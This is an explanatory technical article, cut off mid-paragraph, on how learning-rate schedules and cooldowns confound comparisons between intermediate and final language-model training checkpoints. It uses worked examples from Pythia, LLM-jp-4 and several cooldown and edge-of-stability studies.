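# Learning-rate schedule as a confound when interpreting intermediate training checkpoints

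## How cosine decay ties a checkpoint's learning rate to its age

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps. To study how a model develops, researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint and the final one share an architecture, a starting point and a source of data, so comparing them seems to isolate the effect of further training.

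An early checkpoint has seen less data than the final model, and in most runs it was also saved when the learning rate was higher. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. It starts high and ends low, and under the most common schedule its value depends on how much of the run has passed. A difference between the early checkpoint and the final model may therefore come from the amount of data, the learning rate, or both. This makes the learning-rate schedule a confound (a variable that changes along with the one under study) in nearly every comparison of checkpoints from a single run.

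### Steps, tokens and the cosine formula

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each training step, it predicts the next token throughout a batch of text. The loss measures how wrong the predictions were, and an algorithm called the optimizer changes each weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate scales that change. Batch size usually stays fixed during a run, so the number of tokens processed is proportional to the number of steps.

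A constant learning rate rarely gives the best model. The weights start out random, and large early updates can ruin the run, so the rate climbs from near zero to its peak over a short warmup. Much later in training, a high rate keeps the weights fluctuating instead of settling, and lowering it reduces the loss quickly. Annealing, or cooldown, is the part of training when the learning rate falls towards its final value. A checkpoint is called annealed if it was saved after that fall and unannealed if it was saved while the rate was still high.

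Cosine decay lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. Let t be the current step, W the step at which warmup ends, T the step at which the run will end, η_max the peak rate and η_min the final rate. During warmup the rate is η_max · t/W. After warmup it is

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) · [1 + cos(π · (t − W)/(T − W))]

The fraction inside the cosine grows from 0 at the end of warmup to 1 at the end of the run, so the bracket shrinks from 2 to 0. The curve is almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

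The cosine formula includes T, the total number of training steps, so the learning rate at step 2,000 depends on a run length chosen before training begins. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) documents an extreme case in diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. All of its checkpoints were taken at step 2,000. For some runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers had set the schedule to 2,000 steps, and the learning rate had dropped to 1% of its peak. For other runs of the same model they had set no length, so the software used a default of 20,345,053 steps, and the rate was still rising through warmup at 9.83% of its peak. A larger model, stopped at step 2,000 of a 20,000-step schedule, was at 98.0% of its peak. Zhang and colleagues describe the two sorts of 0.5B checkpoint as "not interchangeable", and they compare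 models only within one schedule.

The same case shows that a low learning rate does not by itself make a checkpoint annealed. A model at 9.83% during warmup has not yet been through the high-rate phase whose effects annealing is supposed to settle.

### Pythia as a worked example

Much of the research on how language models develop uses the Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which were built for studying training and come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each was trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, about 300 billion tokens in total, on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. The learning rate warms up over the first 1% of training, until step 1,430, then follows a cosine decay to 10% of its peak.

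At step 14,300, a tenth of the way through training, the fraction inside the cosine is 12,870/141,570, or 0.091. The cosine of π times that is 0.959, so the learning rate is 0.1 + 0.45 × 1.959 = 0.98 of the peak. The same calculation gives 88% of the peak a quarter of the way through, 56% at the halfway point, 23% at three quarters and 12% at nine tenths.

Two stretches of the run make the consequence plain. Between step 1,430 and step 14,300 the amount of data grows tenfold while the learning rate drops by less than 2%. Between step 14,300 and step 143,000 the data grows tenfold again, and this time the rate falls by a factor of almost ten. Checkpoints from the first tenth of the run, once warmup is over, therefore differ from one another almost purely in data. Set any of them beside the final model and the difference in learning rate is about as large as the schedule can make it. (The twelve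 checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,000 all fall within warmup, where the rate is rising steeply, so they have a confound of their own, running in the opposite direction.)

The size of the problem also depends on the size of the model, at least in the popular comparison between a compute-optimal model and an overtrained one. A model is compute-optimal when it has trained on the amount of data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 models trained from scratch, uses the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers can compare the Pythia checkpoint nearest that ratio with the last one. EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-70M* lists exact parameter counts, which researchers can use to work out the step and the learning rate.

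| Pythia model | Step at 20 tokens per parameter | Share of the run | Learning rate, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 672 | 0.5% | 47%, still in warmup |
| 160M | 1,548 | 1.1% | 100% |
| 410M | 3,866 | 2.7% | 99.9% |
| 1B | 9,649 | 6.7% | 99% |
| 1.4B | 13,491 | 9.4% | 98% |
| 2.8B | 26,466 | 18.5% | 93% |
| 6.9B | 65,396 | 46% | 62% |
| 12B | 112,973 | 79% | 20% |

Between its compute-optimal checkpoint and its final one, the 160M model's training data grows 92-fold and its learning rate goes through its entire fall. The 12B model trains on only 27% more data between the two checkpoints, and its learning rate goes through roughly the last tenth of the fall. If researchers found that the difference between the two checkpoints shrank as models grew, they would learn very little about overtraining, because the extra data and the fall in the learning rate could each cause the difference,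 and both shrink with model size.

Repeating a run with different random seeds does not separate the effect of learning rate from that of training age. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size, and varied the seeds that determine the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Researchers can use these runs to estimate how much of a difference between two checkpoints might be due to chance. But the ten runs at each size share the same hyperparameters and so have the same learning rate at each step, which means that averaging over them only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect.

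The learning-rate schedule also differs between releases of the suite. In the first release, still available as v0, the 6.9B and 12B models decayed to a rate of zero, while the smaller ones stopped at 10% of the peak. EleutherAI retrained all the models with a 10% floor and found no difference in benchmark performance. This is weak evidence that the last part of the decay has little effect on benchmarks, although the retraining also changed the batch size of three of the models.

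### A schedule that leaves the end open

Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. If the final decay takes D steps, the schedule has three pieces:

η(t) = η_max · t/W during warmup, up to step W

η(t) = η_max from step W to step T − D

η(t) = η_max · [1 − √((t − (T − D))/D)] over the last D steps

The square-root shape is one of several options. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives this version, with D set to about 20% of the number of steps in the stable phase. Most of the drop comes early. The rate falls to half its peak a quarter of the way through the decay and to 29% at the midpoint.

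T matters only once the decay begins. Until then the run can go on indefinitely, and every checkpoint after warmup has the same learning rate. A researcher can therefore start a short side run from an unannealed checkpoint, lower the learning rate in that run, and let the main run continue unchanged. The side run is called a cooldown branch, and its last checkpoint is an annealed model of known age.

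In *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) chose WSD over cosine decay because cosine ties the learning rate to a stopping point fixed in advance, so an intermediate checkpoint "has already undergone partial decay". For their 8B model they ran three cooldown branches of 100,000 steps each, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. On each branch, benchmark scores rose quickly once the learning rate started to fall. Using WSD does not seem to reduce quality either. In a trial of 100,000 steps, WSD with a decay of 20,000 steps reached a lower final loss than cosine.

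### Four models where a cosine run gives two

To separate data from learning rate takes four models, in what experimenters call a two-by-two comparison:

| | Unannealed | Annealed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the data | A | B |
| Late in the data | C | D |

A cosine run supplies roughly A and D. "Roughly" because the final rate may not be zero, and because a checkpoint from the middle of the run, at 56% of the peak, belongs in neither column. The difference a researcher sees is D − A, and it breaks down as

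D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

where B − A is what annealing does to the early model and D − B is what the additional data does when both models are annealed. Without B, only the sum is known.

As a hypothetical example, suppose A scores 60 on a test and D scores 80. The 20-point difference is due entirely to the data if B would have scored 60 and C 80, and entirely to annealing if those two scores were reversed. The cosine run gives the same results in both cases, so measuring A and D more carefully can't distinguish between them.

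Another possibility is that B and C would both have scored 65. Annealing then adds 5 points to the early model and 15 to the late one, and the additional data adds 5 points to unannealed models and 15 to annealed ones. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Its size is (D − C) − (B − A), here 10 points. Because of the interaction, no single number describes how much of the 20-point gap comes from annealing. It is 5 points if the annealing happens early and 15 if it happens late. Annealing might do more late in a run because there is more in the weights for a lower rate to bring out. Testing this requires annealing both the early and the late checkpoint and measuring each property separately.

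The main run and first two branches of LLM-jp-4 provide benchmark scores for all four cells, at 2.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens. A cooldown branch keeps training on new data while its learning rate falls. The branch that ended at 2.1 trillion tokens left the main run about 0.2 trillion tokens earlier, so the right comparison is the main-run checkpoint at 2.1 trillion, not the checkpoint the branch started from. If the decay is 20% as long as the stable phase, comparing a branch with its starting checkpoint would attribute the effect of 20% more data to annealing.

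### Two kinds of undertrained model

"Undertrained" can describe two different kinds of model. An early checkpoint from a long run has seen little data, and its learning rate is still high. The final model from a short run may have seen the same number of tokens, but it is annealed because it completed its own learning-rate schedule.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) studies a 600-million-parameter model whose training stopped at step 154,000 of a planned 240,000 and never resumed because the cloud account it ran on no longer exists. The paper treats this unfinished model as a conservative lower bound on what the recipe could have delivered. That is reasonable for the loss, but for any particular ability it assumes that annealing can only help, which needs to be tested.

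Qi and colleagues trained 1B models on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete cosine schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion tokens. They used a warmup of 10% and a final rate of 10% of the peak. By the formula, the intermediate checkpoints were at 99.8% and 94% of the peak rate, while the short runs had finished at 10%.

| Tokens seen | Model | Average accuracy, six multiple-choice benchmarks | MATH level 1, solved within 16 attempts |
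|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Short run | 46.43% | 17.85% |
| 20 billion | Intermediate checkpoint | 46.07% | 11.44% |
| 40 billion | Short run | 49.38% | 17.96% |
| 40 billion | Intermediate checkpoint | 49.06% | 9.38% |

The last column gives results on the easiest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, after brief fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. The short runs score higher on every test, but the margins vary widely. The gap is about a third of a percentage point on multiple-choice questions, while on the MATH problems the intermediate checkpoint at 40 billion tokens solves about half as many as the short run.

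For the multiple-choice average, we can break down D − A using measured scores, because the 1B model that completed 160 billion tokens scored 52.30%. This final model scored 3.24 points higher than the intermediate checkpoint at 40 billion tokens. The short run scored 0.32 points above the checkpoint and 2.92 points below the final model, so the naive comparison would have been nearly right on this measure. On the mathematics problems, it would have been badly misleading. The intermediate checkpoints alone would suggest that doubling the data from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowered the score from 11.44% to 9.38%, but the finished runs show no change.

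Each row comes from a single pretraining run, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be noise. The short runs also differ from the intermediate checkpoints in more than annealing, because they are not cooldown branches. If warmup took 10% of each schedule, the 160-billion-token run spent its first 16 billion tokens warming up, so its 20-billion-token checkpoint had trained for only 4 billion tokens after warmup, compared with 18 billion for the short run. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to missing decay and missing data repetition and do not discuss warmup. The mathematics gap is larger at 40 billion tokens, where warmup matters less, which suggests that warmup is not the main cause.

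### Which questions the schedule confounds

Early checkpoints are still worth studying. Researchers can test what a checkpoint can do, what its activations contain, and how it responds to fine-tuning, and the results are true of that set of weights whatever the learning rate was. The schedule is a confound only when they use the checkpoint to infer what a model would be like if it had trained only this long, because a cosine run never produces that model. Papers often switch from the first kind of claim to the second within a sentence. For example, "The ability is absent at step 10,000" describes a checkpoint, but "Models need more than 20 billion tokens to learn the ability" is a claim about training in general, which the checkpoint alone cannot support.

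Comparisons between runs on the same schedule are safer. *ZEMA* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, reports results partway through a cosine schedule of 3.2 billion tokens. It states that a run ending at 0.4 billion tokens would not produce the value reported there, but that the optimizers can still be compared at each checkpoint because they follow the same schedule. The comparison is valid at those checkpoints, but the ranking may differ for finished models, because one optimizer may gain more from annealing than another.

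### What else changes while the rate falls

Even a complete two-by-two comparison isolates the learning rate only if nothing else changes with it, and developers often save other changes for the end of training. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, trained a Tamil model on 43.5 billion tokens at a constant rate, then on 6.5 billion tokens while the rate decayed. During decay they also doubled the context length, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. A difference between the last constant-rate checkpoint and the final model could come from either change.

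The other common confound is the data mix, because developers often save their best or most specialised text for late in training. The comparison in LLM-jp-4 avoids this problem within the first 6.3 trillion tokens. After that, Liu and colleagues switched to a corpus with more mathematics and code and quadrupled the batch size of the 8B model. Later still, they added question-and-answer data and extended the context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Annealed checkpoints from the first and second phases therefore differ in all of these ways as well as in the amount of data.

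Pythia has fewer confounds because its context length and batch size never change, and its training text is shuffled, with no special material at the end. However, Biderman and colleagues also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the dataset with near-duplicates removed. That version holds only 207 billion tokens, so those models train on repeated text from about step 98,700 onwards. By then the learning rate is down to about 30% of its peak, so repetition coincides with low learning rates for the rest of the run. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass hurts benchmark scores, but this leaves open how it affects memorization or internal representations.

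The last item on the list changes even when nobody intends it. Weight decay is a steady pull of every weight towards zero, which developers add to keep weights from growing too large. In AdamW, the optimizer used for LLM-jp-4 and many other language models, the standard update at each step is

w ← w − η · (gradient step) − η · λ · w

where w is a weight and λ the weight-decay coefficient. The strength of the pull is the product η · λ, so it weakens in proportion as the learning rate falls. With the LLM-jp-4 settings of λ = 0.1 and a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, each step at the peak shrinks a weight by 0.003% of its value, and by the end of the decay the shrinkage has stopped. For the loss this hardly needs separate treatment, since it is part of what lowering the learning rate means in AdamW. It matters more for measurements that depend on the size of the weights themselves. To separate the weaker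 pull from the smaller steps, a researcher would need a further cooldown branch in which λ rises as η falls, so that their product stays constant.

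## Cooldown experiments: what changes when only the learning rate falls

On a cooldown branch, the loss typically drops steeply after barely falling for a long time. Much of that drop can be explained without reference to language, using a model with a single weight.

### One weight and a noisy gradient

Suppose the loss depends on one weight w through

L(w) = ½ · h · w²

The best value of w is zero, and h is the curvature, which measures how strongly the loss bends upwards on either side. The exact gradient is hw, but each training step uses only one batch of text, so it works with hw plus an error ξ. Let ξ be random, with mean zero and variance σ². A step is then

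w ← w − η(hw + ξ) = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

Each step pulls w towards zero by a fixed fraction and also knocks it by a random amount proportional to the learning rate. After enough steps the pull and the knocks balance. Let V be the average of w² at that point. Another step leaves V unchanged, and because ξ is independent of w the two contributions simply add:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²

Solving for V gives ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), and multiplying by h/2 converts it into loss:

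excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

Training on more data cannot remove this excess while η is constant. When ηh is small, the excess is close to ησ²/4, so it barely depends on the curvature, and halving the learning rate roughly halves it.

Where curvature matters is in how long the weight takes to settle. Without noise, each step multiplies the distance from zero by 1 − ηh, which brings it down to about 37% of its starting value in 1/(ηh) steps. Here are two directions, one steep and one flat, at two learning rates:

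| | Steep, h = 100 | Flat, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss once settled, η = 0.01 | 0.005 σ² | 0.0025 σ² |
| Excess loss once settled, η = 0.001 | 0.00026 σ² | 0.00025 σ² |
| Settling time, η = 0.01 | 1 step | 10,000 steps |
| Settling time, η = 0.001 | 10 steps | 100,000 steps |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the excess loss in the steep direction 19-fold within a few dozen steps. A factor of 10 comes from the smaller noise in each update, and a factor of 1.9 comes from the term 2 − ηh, which rises from 1 to 1.9.

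In the flat direction, the settled values mostly don't matter because the weight takes so long to reach them. For most of training, the loss in this direction comes from the distance the weight still has to cover, and a cooldown only slows its progress. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001 remove about 2% of that loss, while a thousand at 0.01 would have removed 18%.

By the same arithmetic, if curvature and noise stay fixed, the total loss is a sum over directions, and annealing removes the same amount of loss from the steep directions whenever it happens. In the two-by-two comparison, the gain from annealing the early model, B − A, then nearly equals the gain from annealing the late one, D − C, so there is almost no interaction. An interaction in the loss therefore means that the noise or the curvature changed during training.

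The noise may change during a run, since earlier measurements cited in *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) show that gradient noise grows over training. The paper combines these measurements with a standard upper bound on the loss of a convex (bowl-shaped) problem at a constant learning rate. Like the one-weight model, the bound has a starting-point term that shrinks with every step and a noise term, ησ², that does not. The paper concludes that lowering the rate should matter more in longer runs. In its experiments, the advantage of decaying to zero over decaying to 10% of the peak did grow with the number of tokens per parameter.

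In one experiment, a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate decayed linearly to zero, reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a linear decay to 10% of the peak rate. Most researchers would call both models annealed. Someone who compared them without checking the final learning rate could conclude that training on two and a half times as much data had made the model worse.

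EleutherAI retrained the two largest Pythia models with a final learning rate of 10% of the peak instead of zero, and benchmark scores did not change. This seems to be evidence against an advantage from decaying to zero. But those models saw only about 44 and 25 tokens per parameter, where decaying to zero should help less, and benchmark scores may be too coarse to reflect a small change in loss.

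### The river valley

A real model has millions or billions of weights, and the curvature of its loss differs greatly between directions. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss surface as a river valley, with steep walls and a river that descends gently along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls while moving quickly downstream. When the rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the weights sink towards the river.

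Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the direction of least curvature. The loss at any point near it is the sum of a river part, the height of the river, and a hill part, the height above the river. In the conference version of the paper, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that after t steps at a constant rate η, the weights have moved downstream by an amount roughly proportional to η · t, while the hill part is proportional to η. For noisy training, the proof assumes an idealised surface with a straight river and noise that acts only across the valley. The result generalises the table above by showing that time at a high rate reduces the loss along the flat direction, and lowering the rate reduces it along the steep ones.

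The hill part of the loss comes from the current learning rate, so it complicates comparisons between checkpoints and makes an unannealed checkpoint look less trained than it is. This picture also explains why the loss in a warmup-stable-decay run stays above that of a cosine run for most of training and often ends below it.

Wen and colleagues checked the shape of the loss landscape by averaging the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. When both checkpoints came from the constant-rate phase, the loss dipped between them, as one would expect if they sat on opposite walls of a valley. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, the loss fell steadily from the earlier to the later.

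If a cooldown only brings the weights down the walls, raising the learning rate again should send them back up without losing the distance travelled along the river. Wen and colleagues tested this with a schedule in which the main run continues from the cooled checkpoint instead of going back to the one before the cooldown. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and collected finished checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. These checkpoints performed about as well as those from separate cosine runs tuned for each length, and slightly better than those from a schedule that discards the cooldowns.

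Earlier work found that raising a model's learning rate again after a full cosine decay hurts its performance, and that recovering that performance takes a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues suggest that the long cosine decay itself does some damage, which a short cooldown after a high constant rate avoids. If this conjecture is right, two models with the same final learning rate need not be in the same state. A cooldown branch is a good substitute for a short cosine run, though perhaps not an exact one.

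Wen and colleagues also suggest why language should produce such a valley. Some tokens are almost fully determined by what precedes them, as in a statement of fact, while others could reasonably be any of dozens of words. They argue that the predictable tokens shape the river and the uncertain ones the walls. If so, a model would learn facts while the learning rate is high, and annealing would mainly improve its probabilities where the text is ambiguous. This would help researchers date when knowledge appears in a model, but Wen and colleagues demonstrate it in a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one alone.

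### The same curves in an image classifier

Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, asked whether any of this is specific to language models by training two networks with warmup-stable-decay. One was a language model with the Pythia layout and about 160 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens with the last 20% of steps in cooldown. The other was an image classifier with 334,000 parameters, trained for about 50 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The classifier needed a longer cooldown, 35% of its steps, to match a cosine schedule. Belloni and colleagues stopped it short of perfect accuracy because a language model never gets close to zero loss either.

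In both networks, loss fell slowly at the constant rate and quickly in the cooldown, and mixtures of checkpoints gave the same two shapes that Wen and colleagues had found. Sharpness, here the curvature in the steepest direction, tended to rise in both as the learning rate fell. Belloni and colleagues also compared the direction the weights moved late in the constant phase with their direction at the start of the cooldown. The cooldown direction lay more in the steep part of the surface, as expected if the weights had begun descending a wall.

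The mix of predictable and unpredictable tokens cannot be the general reason for the valley, because an image classifier predicts no tokens. A broader version of the idea could still hold, since some photographs are harder to label than others. More important for the study of checkpoints, rising sharpness and falling loss during cooldown are not evidence of anything specific to language, because an image classifier with 334,000 parameters and ten categories shows both.

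### The ceiling on curvature

In the one-weight model, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If the curvature h exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so each step lands further away on the other side of the minimum and the weight diverges. The excess loss formula has the same limit, since its denominator reaches zero at ηh = 2. Lowering the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the curvature limit from 200 to 2,000.

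Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training often reaches the ceiling. When they trained networks on the full dataset at every step, so that there was no batch noise, sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling over longer stretches. They called this the edge of stability. It can't happen in a fixed quadratic, where the curvature h never changes. In a real network the curvature depends on the weights, and something keeps returning them to regions where training doesn't diverge at the current learning rate.

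It was hard to test whether language-model pretraining also stays at the edge, because measuring curvature in a large model is expensive and because batch noise and AdamW's rescaling of each weight both move the threshold away from 2/η. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss at each checkpoint with its local quadratic approximation, then simulated further training on that approximation at a range of learning rates, using the same batches each time. The critical rate is the lowest rate at which the weights diverged, and a model is at the edge if its training rate is close to that. In one example, the approximation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

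The analysis of critical learning rates covered more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Most runs used a warmup-stable-decay schedule with 20% of the steps in decay. The critical rate was close to the training rate at many checkpoints across all model sizes, so training at the edge of stability is common in language models too.

Models do not always train at the edge of stability, where the critical learning rate is close to the training rate, and learning-rate decay is one of the exceptions. The critical rate moved above the training rate during a cosine decay and after an abrupt cut. In some runs it then came back down towards the training rate and the model returned to the edge, but after a large enough cut it stayed well above the training rate for the rest of the run.

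Small batches were another exception. With the smallest model, runs with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences spent much of the constant phase at the edge, but at 256 sequences the simulation stayed stable after the early part of training at every rate Cai and colleagues tried. Runs with a peak rate of 0.04, far above the useful range, were past the edge. Their critical rate averaged only a tenth of the training rate, and they ended with a higher loss.

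The learning rate therefore partly controls sharpness. A high rate limits how sharp the model can get, and lowering the rate raises that limit. In the simple formula, a cosine decay to 10% of the peak raises the limit tenfold, so sharpness could rise along the run even if the data stopped contributing anything. If late checkpoints of a cosine run are sharper than early ones, a researcher needs a constant-rate comparison before attributing the difference to longer training. But after a large cut, sharpness stays below the limit, and a decay to zero removes the limit altogether, so the final learning rate alone does not predict how sharp the finished model will be.

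Cai and colleagues warn that a quadratic can be a poor model of training. In their language-model runs, the loss consistently curved slightly downwards in some directions, though after warmup this curvature was at most a tenth as large as the largest upward curvature. A quadratic has no minimum in such a direction, so gradient descent on it diverges at any learning rate, whereas real training continues without trouble. They had to cancel out the downward curvature before they could look for the edge. The one-weight derivation therefore describes only the steep walls of the valley, not the whole surface.

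### Cooldown branches in practice

Hu and colleagues named the warmup-stable-decay schedule in their 2024 paper on MiniCPM, a family of small language models, although several groups had independently studied constant learning rates with a final cooldown. The MiniCPM team saw the loss stay high during the constant-rate run and drop sharply on the cooldown branches. They also noted that curvature rose during the decay. Later that year, Hägele and colleagues studied the schedule in more depth. They found that it matched or beat a cosine schedule, that a cooldown of about 20% of the run worked well, and that benchmark scores improved along with the loss.

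The LLM-jp-4 branches are a recent large example. Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end of their second pretraining phase, after about 10 trillion tokens, and benchmark scores again rose sharply. The rise was especially large on grade-school mathematics and on a set of hard reasoning tasks in which the model writes out its steps.

This resembles the result of Qi and colleagues, whose unannealed checkpoints did almost as well as finished models on multiple-choice questions but far worse on mathematics. The gap could arise because small errors accumulate in a long answer, even if annealing doesn't teach the model any mathematics. If annealing raised the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 99%, the chance of getting all 50 steps of an answer right would rise from 36% to 61%. The same improvement would be hard to notice on a question with a one-letter answer.

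In trials on a smaller model, Liu and colleagues found that the length of the cooldown affected the result substantially more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at the usual cosine minimum, and that longer cooldowns kept helping over the range they tested. Wen and colleagues found that results changed little when the length varied around 10% of the run, provided that the cooldown didn't begin just after a random spike in the loss. For a two-by-two comparison, it is safest to give the early and late checkpoints the same cooldown and to start neither cooldown near a spike.

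### Nine orders of the same data

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) isolated the cooldown more tightly by starting every branch in their main experiments from the same checkpoint. The checkpoint was a language model with 210 million parameters, trained for 26,400 steps, or 2.7 billion tokens. Each branch then ran for another 6,600 steps, to 3.4 billion tokens in total, while the learning rate fell to zero. The branches differed in the shape of the decay. With x as the fraction of the cooldown completed, the shapes included 1 − √x, which drops early, and 1 − x², which is still at 75% of the constant rate halfway through.

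For each shape they trained nine models on the same stretch of data in nine different random orders. They then averaged the weights of the nine models into one, and used it to split the final loss into two parts:

bias = loss of the averaged model − loss of a reference model

variance = average loss of the nine models − loss of the averaged model

The reference was an average of models after a much longer cooldown, ending at 59,400 steps. Bias measures how far the branches as a group fall short of that reference, and variance measures how much each branch loses because it ends at a different point from the others.

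Cooldown shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had lower bias but higher variance than shapes that cut it early. The sum of bias and variance was lowest for 1 − √x and for a straight line that starts at 70% of the constant rate. Dremov and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 60 million parameters and on a second dataset. In river-valley terms, averaging nine models cancels most of their scatter across the valley and leaves their common position along it, so models trained with a low-bias shape got further downstream.

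Validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with the loss, closely followed the learning rate down in every branch. The learning rate halfway through a cooldown therefore roughly determines how annealed the checkpoint is at that point, and two such checkpoints of the same age can differ considerably if their cooldowns have different shapes. Changing how quickly AdamW discounts past gradients moved the final perplexity by as much as the choice of shape did. Because "annealed" covers a range of models, a paper that uses the word should describe the cooldown's shape and optimizer settings.

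Weight decay also weakens as the learning rate falls. Dremov and colleagues repeated some cooldowns with weight decay switched off. The result was slightly worse with the 1 − √x shape and sometimes better with shapes that keep the learning rate high. The small difference for the 1 − √x shape suggests that weaker weight decay plays only a minor part in annealing's effect on the loss. They did not examine the size of the weights or the geometry of the activations, where it may matter more.

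Two of their measurements directly support the river-valley picture. They plotted the loss around the weights along two directions: the line from the start of the cooldown to its end, and the direction of the next ten optimizer steps. At the start of the cooldown, the plot showed a valley running along the first direction. By the end, it showed only a basin. They also compared each new gradient with AdamW's running average of recent gradients. Before the cooldown, the two were slightly opposed, as they would be if the weights kept crossing the valley and turning back. During the cooldown, their alignment rose until it was slightly positive.

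Cooldown also affects how well a model retains recent training data. After training, Dremov and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each training batch, taken in the original order. The unannealed model did markedly better on the batches it had seen most recently. In the annealed models this advantage followed a different pattern across batches, and it faded for the very last ones because the learning rate was by then too low for them to change the model much. Anyone who uses intermediate checkpoints to study memorization or forgetting should expect an early checkpoint from a cosine run to predict the text it was just trained on better than older text, partly because its learning rate is high, and should expect a much smaller difference in the final model.

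### Do the internal features improve?

The results so far concern the loss surface and the model's predictions, not its internal representations. Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the weights are perturbed. It can increase without any change in what the model's activations contain, so it isn't evidence that annealing makes the model's features cleaner or easier to read.

Every 1,000 steps during the cooldown, Dremov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of each layer of the language model to predict the next token. They trained each probe for 2,000 steps on 1 million tokens, then measured its perplexity on text held out from the training data.

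The probes improved at every layer during the cooldown, with the largest relative gains in the last layers. In the appendix, Dremov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deeper layers refine their features more in late training. But in the main text, they call the experiment a first step towards understanding what changes inside the model, and say they "did not arrive at useful conclusions".

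The caution is justified, for reasons that apply to many similar experiments. First, the paper reports no matching probes on a run that continued at the constant rate. The model read about 0.7 billion new tokens during the cooldown, a quarter of what it had seen before. Some of the improvement may come from this extra training, and we can't tell how much without a control.

The probes also started from different weights at different checkpoints, because each began as a copy of the model's current unembedding matrix, the last weight matrix, which turns a hidden state into a score for every possible next token. That matrix has about 39 million entries in this model, and training on 1 million tokens won't change it much. A probe on the last layer therefore nearly reproduces the model's own output, so its perplexity had to fall when the model's did. The large gains in the last layers may reflect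 this more than any change in the features there.

Finally, a probe that predicts the next token is doing the task that the loss already measures. If the weights sit partway up the wall of the loss valley, activations will be slightly off at every layer and the probe will predict slightly worse, even if every feature of the finished model is already present. Moving the weights down would improve the probe's predictions without making any feature clearer in a sense that matters to interpretability researchers.

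A more informative experiment would continue the main run for the same 6,600 steps at the constant rate and probe both models. The probes would start from the same random weights at every checkpoint and train until they stopped improving. They would also be tested on properties other than the next token, such as the grammatical role of a word. If probes still performed better on the cooled model, that would suggest its representations are clearer. This experiment shows only that next-token information becomes easier to read out while the learning rate falls.

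### When a ranking survives the decay

Cooling every candidate takes compute, so researchers often compare unannealed models and assume that the better one will still be better after annealing. In the one-weight model, the loss before decay is the sum of a part that will remain and a part that the decay will remove. This suggests that the order will not change if the removable part is about the same for every candidate, but may change if one of them trained at a higher learning rate or with noisier gradients.

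Suppose one run has a lasting loss of 2.50 plus 0.10 that decay removes, while another, at a lower learning rate, has 2.55 plus 0.01. The second run has the lower loss before the decay (2.56 against 2.60), but the first has the lower loss afterwards (2.50 against 2.55). A similar reversal occurs in real comparisons of warmup-stable-decay with cosine, where the warmup-stable-decay run trails for most of training and often finishes ahead.

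*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, September 2026) tested a case where the order ought to hold through a cooldown. To study how long warmup should last, the paper compared warmup lengths in runs that held the learning rate constant afterwards. This left open whether the best length before decay would also be the best after it. To check, Topollai and Choromanska trained a 100-million-parameter model at six peak learning rates, with five warmup lengths for each, and branched off cooldowns at five points in training. Each cooldown lowered the rate linearly to zero over 5,000 steps. They ranked the warmup lengths at each peak rate immediately before and after cooldown, across the 128 branches that finished.

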